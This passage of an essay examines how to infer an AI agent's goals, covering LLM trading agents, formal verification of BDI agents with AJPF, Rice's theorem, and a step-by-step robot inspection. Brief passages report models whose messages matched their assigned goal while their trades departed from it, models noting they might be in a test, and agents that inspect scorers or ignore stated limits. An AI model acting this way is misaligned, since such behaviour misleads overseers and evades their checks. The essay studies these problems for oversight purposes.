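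Models' statements about their goals were more reliable in the investment experiment. At the end of the runs that combined pressure with a change of goal, Arike and colleagues asked each model what goal it was following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which drifted least, never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini, which drifted most, did so in a large majority of runs.

These answers don't show that the models could observe their own goals. Each model could see the record of its trades when it answered, and anyone who read that record could have inferred the same goal. The models were in this respect more like the module in the blue-minimizing robot than like SHRDLU. Menon and colleagues also found that with less explicit prompts, models often wrote messages that matched the assigned goal while making investments that departed from it.

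A model could also write a misleading plan because it had goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a future model, GPT-10, whose plan for a Valentine's Day party secretly serves some other purpose. They think this is unlikely, because a model inside a language agent wouldn't know that its answers controlled an agent, and it could pursue a long plan only by storing it in files that people can read. Keeping plans in readable files is still an advantage of such agents. But the argument that the model wouldn't know its role doesn't apply to the trading agents, because their prompts described their job and the tools they could use. Menon and colleagues also found some transcripts in which a model wrote that it might be in a test.

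### Goals and limits

Even when an agent's actions are visible, it can be hard to tell whether they serve the written goal. Suppose an agent taking a programming test leaves the problems alone for a while and examines the program that scores the test.

This has at least two possible explanations. The agent may be pursuing its assigned task by means that nobody wanted, since knowing how the scorer works helps it get a high score. Or training may have given it a tendency to investigate scorers whatever its task is. Telling these explanations apart would require varying the task and the scoring separately. The agent's written reasoning would be relevant evidence, but it might leave out the real influence, as models' written reasoning did in the experiments by Turpin and Chen.

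A prompt can also limit how an agent pursues its goal, for example by telling it to leave the scoring program alone. A model may follow the stated goal much more reliably than the stated limit.

Suppose we add the line "Do not enter cell 4" to the robot's memory. The robot can't get from cell 3 to cell 5 without passing through cell 4, so it should stay where it is. If it drives to cell 5 anyway, its goal line clearly controls where it goes, and it will pass any test that changes only the number of the target cell. To discover that it ignores the limit, we would have to check which cells it crossed.

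## What does reading the code reveal about an agent's objectives?

At present, nobody can prove that a language model will follow an instruction such as "Do not enter cell 4", so we have to test the agent by running it many times. For some hand-written agents, a computer can prove from the code that they will follow such an instruction. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are best suited to this because another program can look up in their memory the beliefs they held when they chose a plan.

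### Checking every choice an agent can make

A *model checker* is a program that goes through every state another program can reach to test whether a given property always holds. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) describe applying one to BDI agents written in Gwendolen, a descendant of AgentSpeak. Their checker, AJPF, runs the agent's own program and tries every combination of things the agent might perceive.

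They state the properties as formulas in which B means "the agent believes", I means "the agent intends" and ◇ means "at some future time". They would want a safe agent to satisfy this one, for example:

B(*p* ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ ¬I *p*

Such an agent never intends to bring about *p* if it believes *p* will eventually lead to something bad. Fisher and his colleagues also checked an agent for flying unmanned aircraft against a few of the official Rules of the Air. They proved, for instance, that whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it also believes it has clearance to taxi.

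Dennis, in a later paper also titled *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. An agent has one plan to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and another to follow a path if it believes there is a path. The property to check is that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. Each belief can be present or absent, so there are four cases. If the programmer has given the path plan priority, the agent passes in three cases and fails when it believes there is both an obstacle and a path. Dennis says the method typically finds errors of this kind.

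Real agents have many more cases. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, checked the agent of a satellite that had to take up the middle position in a line of satellites. It had three thrusters, and each could switch to a second fuel line if the first one broke. The first two rows of the table assume that the satellite always gets a plan and that its plans work, while the third assumes only that it gets a plan:

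| What can break | What the agent eventually believes | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | It is holding its position | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One thruster, which a change of fuel line always repairs | It is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| Any of the three thrusters | It is holding its position, or a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 79 minutes |

Dennis and colleagues couldn't check the second property for all three thrusters, because there were too many states. These examples are fairly large for the method. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) mentions an earlier comparison of AJPF with two other checkers in which the largest example had 408 states.

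The satellite code had already gone through simulations and physical tests, but the checker still found gaps. For example, the agent had no suitable plan for a thruster that broke again after a successful repair. The programmers added plans for such cases.

### What the proofs are about

All these properties concern what an agent believes, intends or does. Fisher and his colleagues show why this matters with a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. They proved that the robot believes it can leave only if it believes that it has found someone or that the area is empty. The robot may still leave a survivor behind if rubble hides her from its sensors. They don't count this as a fault in its decisions, because it did the best it could with the information it had.

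To prove that the robot will actually find someone, Dennis and colleagues had to add assumptions about the world. If the sensors and motors work correctly and the person stays in one place, a robot searching a grid of nine squares will eventually find her. If she can move, the proof fails, because she and the robot might never be in the same square at the same time.

Fisher and his colleagues think a guarantee about an agent's choices is the most we can reasonably ask for, because nobody has a perfect model of the world. Such a guarantee also distinguishes an agent that causes harm knowingly from one that causes it by mistake. That distinction is very useful for someone who wants to know an agent's objectives, but it depends on what the agent's "beliefs" and "intentions" are in the code.

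AJPF counts an agent as intending something if the agent has it as a goal and has selected a plan for it. By this standard, the household robot intends to clean the room when it drives there and back, even though its plan includes no cleaning. AJPF accepts the programmer's labels without checking them, so someone still has to apply McDermott's renaming test.

A recent example shows how this can matter for beliefs. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built a safety system for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, while a separate Gwendolen agent watches for obstacles. The agent has only one plan:

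```
+too_close : {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped;
```

When a sensor detects an obstacle within 5 cm, the agent sends a stop command and then adds "stopped" to its beliefs. Using AJPF, Benjumea and colleagues proved that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped.

The agent acquires this belief because the last step of its plan adds it, whether or not the wheels are still turning. The agent would still have the property if we deleted stop_moving from the plan. It would also have the property if it never believed it was too close, because the condition would never arise. The test environment that Benjumea and colleagues print supplies "stopped" at random but not "too_close", so it would be worth making sure the condition arises during the check.

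The original requirement was that the robot stop immediately. AJPF cannot express time limits, so the proof covers only stopping eventually. Benjumea and colleagues provide better evidence that the robot really stops. They separately proved that the component that passes on driving commands should replace them with a speed of zero after a stop request. In laboratory tests, they moved obstacles into the robot's way, and it stopped every time it detected one that was too close.

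Assumptions about the world can also hide a fault in the agent's choices. Dennis describes a cruise control agent that could override a driver who accelerated when it wasn't safe. Checking one property of this agent against every combination of inputs took 4,906 states and 32 minutes. By assuming that drivers accelerate only when it is safe and never press both pedals at once, the researchers reduced this to 1,677 states and 8 minutes. They then removed the agent's ability to override the driver. The altered agent no longer had the property for every combination of inputs, but it still passed the check that assumed a careful driver. The researchers recommend a monitor that watches for violations of the assumptions while the system is running. Their monitor detected the careless driving in a motorway simulation.

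### Why no checker works for every program

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs compute something with a given property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether what it computes has that property. This result, known as *Rice's theorem*, rules out a tool that could inspect any program and report whether it will ever act towards a given outcome. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length.

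To see why, suppose someone claims to have a checker that can always find out whether a program will ever move a robot RIGHT. We take any program P that has no access to the motors, and write a new program:

```
  1. Run P.
  2. Move RIGHT.
```

The new program moves the robot only if P eventually finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether P finishes. But Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no procedure can determine this for every program. If one could, somebody could write a program that ran the procedure on its own code and then did the opposite of what it predicted. The claimed checker therefore can't exist.

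If we change step 2 to "Read the goal line and go to the cell it names", the same argument shows that no checker can decide for every program whether its goal expression is operative.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that answers correctly for every program. It doesn't stop inspectors from proving something about a particular program, or from using a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". It also doesn't apply to programs with a fixed amount of memory. Such a program has a limited number of states, so if it runs long enough without new input, it must either stop or repeat a state and then loop forever. All real computers have limited memory, but that alone is little help, because even one kilobyte can be in about 10²⁴⁶⁶ different states.

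The five-cell robot is small enough to check completely. Each time it returns to step 1, what it does next depends only on its current cell and the cell named in its goal line, so there are 25 cases. In every case the robot stops in that goal cell, and the 25 cases take 40 moves in total. The longest search is from cell 1 to cell 5, where the planner tests all 31 sequences and the last one passes.

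We can also allow someone to pick up the robot at any time and put it down in any cell. We then also have to track the moves left in its current plan, which gives 125 states. Once the person leaves the robot alone, it still always ends up in the right cell. But it can now drive into a wall, because in 20 of the 125 states its next move is towards a wall it is already touching. One of these is the earlier case in which someone put it down in cell 5 before it had finished its plan. A model checker would report a sequence of events that leads to such a failure, so the programmer could see what to fix.

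We assumed that the motors and the sensor work as the program expects. If a technician reverses both, the program's goal test still passes in all 25 cases, but the robot stops in cell 1 whenever the goal line names cell 5.

### Is this the program that is running?

A computer doesn't directly execute the source text that people read. A compiler or interpreter translates it, the translated program usually relies on libraries that other people wrote, and the hardware carries out the instructions. An error at any of these stages could make the robot do something the text doesn't describe.

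Verified agents have this problem too. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design for robots that can explain their decisions. For example, an inspector could ask a rover in a nuclear waste store why it can't go to a certain point. The rover's agent would try out the instruction without moving, then reply that the point is too close to a storage drum. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest writing the agent in Gwendolen so that AJPF can check it. But they note that AJPF verifies the source code, while the agent runs as bytecode, a translated form of the program, on a Java virtual machine.

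In the nuclear inspection robot, the component that replaces driving commands with a speed of zero is written in Python. Benjumea and colleagues rewrote its logic in Dafny, a language designed for proofs, and verified that version. Nobody had verified the operating system underneath. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler can give a program behaviour that appears nowhere in its source code.

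Often the explanation is more ordinary. Suppose the five-cell robot's programmer edits its planner to read the goal line instead of using the constant, but forgets to install the new version. An inspector who reads the new source code will conclude that the goal line governs the robot. As long as that line contains a 5, the robot's behavior will match her conclusion. She will discover the mistake only if she changes the 5 in the robot's memory and the robot goes to cell 5 anyway.

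### Shimi and Ngo on structure and behaviour

Some researchers doubt that code is the right place to look for goals. Adam Shimi, who works on AI safety, argued that goal-directedness depends on a system's behaviour, not its structure. People ask whether a system is goal-directed because they want to predict things such as whether it is safe, and its safety depends on what it does. If two systems behaved identically, calling only one of them goal-directed wouldn't help with those predictions. Shimi therefore thought it was misguided to look for a definition of goal-directedness in a system's source code.

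The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied with the example of AlphaGo. The full program searches ahead for its moves, while one of its neural networks can play very well without searching. It would be difficult to tell the two apart by watching them play, but knowing which one searches is very useful for predicting how each will play in positions nobody has seen. Ngo didn't think this required describing every circuit, because "it searches through possible games" already describes internal structure.

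They turned out to disagree less than it first seemed. By "behaviour", Shimi meant everything a system would do in every possible situation. He gave the example of a man who would act the same in all circumstances whether he was angry or only pretending. The difference wouldn't matter to someone who wants to know if the man is about to throw a punch. Shimi accepted that nobody could know this much about a person or a program, and that in practice we have to use what we know about their internal workings. He still thought we could learn a lot about goal-directedness from behaviour alone.

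In a later essay, *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi added that even a structural definition would have to pick out structures that make a system behave in certain ways. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* proposes a definition of this kind. Roughly, an agent is goal-directed if we can separate it into a goal and an optimisation process that pursues it. The original five-cell robot meets this definition, but the robot with a table doesn't.

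Ngo's argument is stronger for an inspector who has the code. She can't test the robot in every situation, but by reading a short planner she can work out what it would do in many situations she will never set up. Even complete knowledge of its behaviour might not be enough. The robot that reads its goal line and the one with a 5 in its planner behave identically as long as nobody changes that line. If she may later have to change it to send the robot somewhere else, she needs to know which robot she has.

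### Inspecting the robot

Suppose this inspector wants to find out whether the line (GOAL (AT ROBOT 5)) governs the robot. She could proceed as follows:

1. Find what reads the expression. She searches the program for every step that uses the goal line. If there is none, the line is only a label. In the original program, step 2 uses it, but this doesn't yet tell her how, since a planner that avoids the named cell reads the line too.
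2. Edit the expression. She writes each of the five numbers in turn and starts the robot from every cell. If it always stops in the cell named, she can rule out a planner with a fixed target and one that avoids the named cell. If she makes some of the edits without restarting the robot, she can also rule out a planner that uses an old copy of the line.
3. Edit the surrounding parts. She changes the default move from LEFT to RIGHT, and nothing happens. This rules out the possibility that the robot reaches cell 5 only because the default move takes it there. When she cuts the search limit to one move, the robot no longer gets to cell 5 from cell 3, so she knows that this result depends on the limit as well as on the goal line.
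4. Vary the environment. She adds a sixth cell at the right-hand end, and the robot still stops in cell 5, so its goal isn't the end of the row. She moves the charger, and the robot ignores it. Each change can rule out a goal that happened to fit the ordinary row equally well, but there will always be other changes she hasn't tried.
5. Confirm which program is running. She compiles the source text herself and compares the result with the file on the robot. If the two are identical, she can rule out an old or altered version, though not a fault in the compiler or the hardware.

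The first step works only if she has read the text of the program the robot is running. The next three are less vulnerable if she carries them out on the robot itself, because she is then observing the running program, even if she read the wrong text.

With a trained network, the first step reveals much less. A language model processes every sentence in its prompt, so the inspector learns nothing from finding that it processes the goal. If she is looking for a goal that the network learned in training, she has no written expression of it to start from. Rajcic and Søgaard call this task probing for unspecified objectives.

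She can still edit a prompt or a network's activations and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests that use interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with a mechanism that stores them. But if an edit to the activations has no effect, she may have edited the wrong place, or there may be no single place to edit. She can change other parts of the network too, but she doesn't know which of its billions of weights correspond to a search limit or a default move.

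Varying the environment works as well for a network as for the robot, but she can try only a small sample of the situations the network might meet. She can easily confirm which network is running if she has both files of weights to compare. A customer who uses a model over the internet can't compare the files and has to rely on the company that runs it.

Engineers can avoid some of these difficulties when they design a system. Fisher and his colleagues, and Luckcuck and colleagues, leave the important decisions to a BDI agent and use neural networks only for narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in camera images. An inspector can then apply all five steps to the agent that makes the decisions. She may be able to prove that a robot always tries to stop when it believes there is an obstacle ahead, but she will have to test the network to find out how often it misses one.
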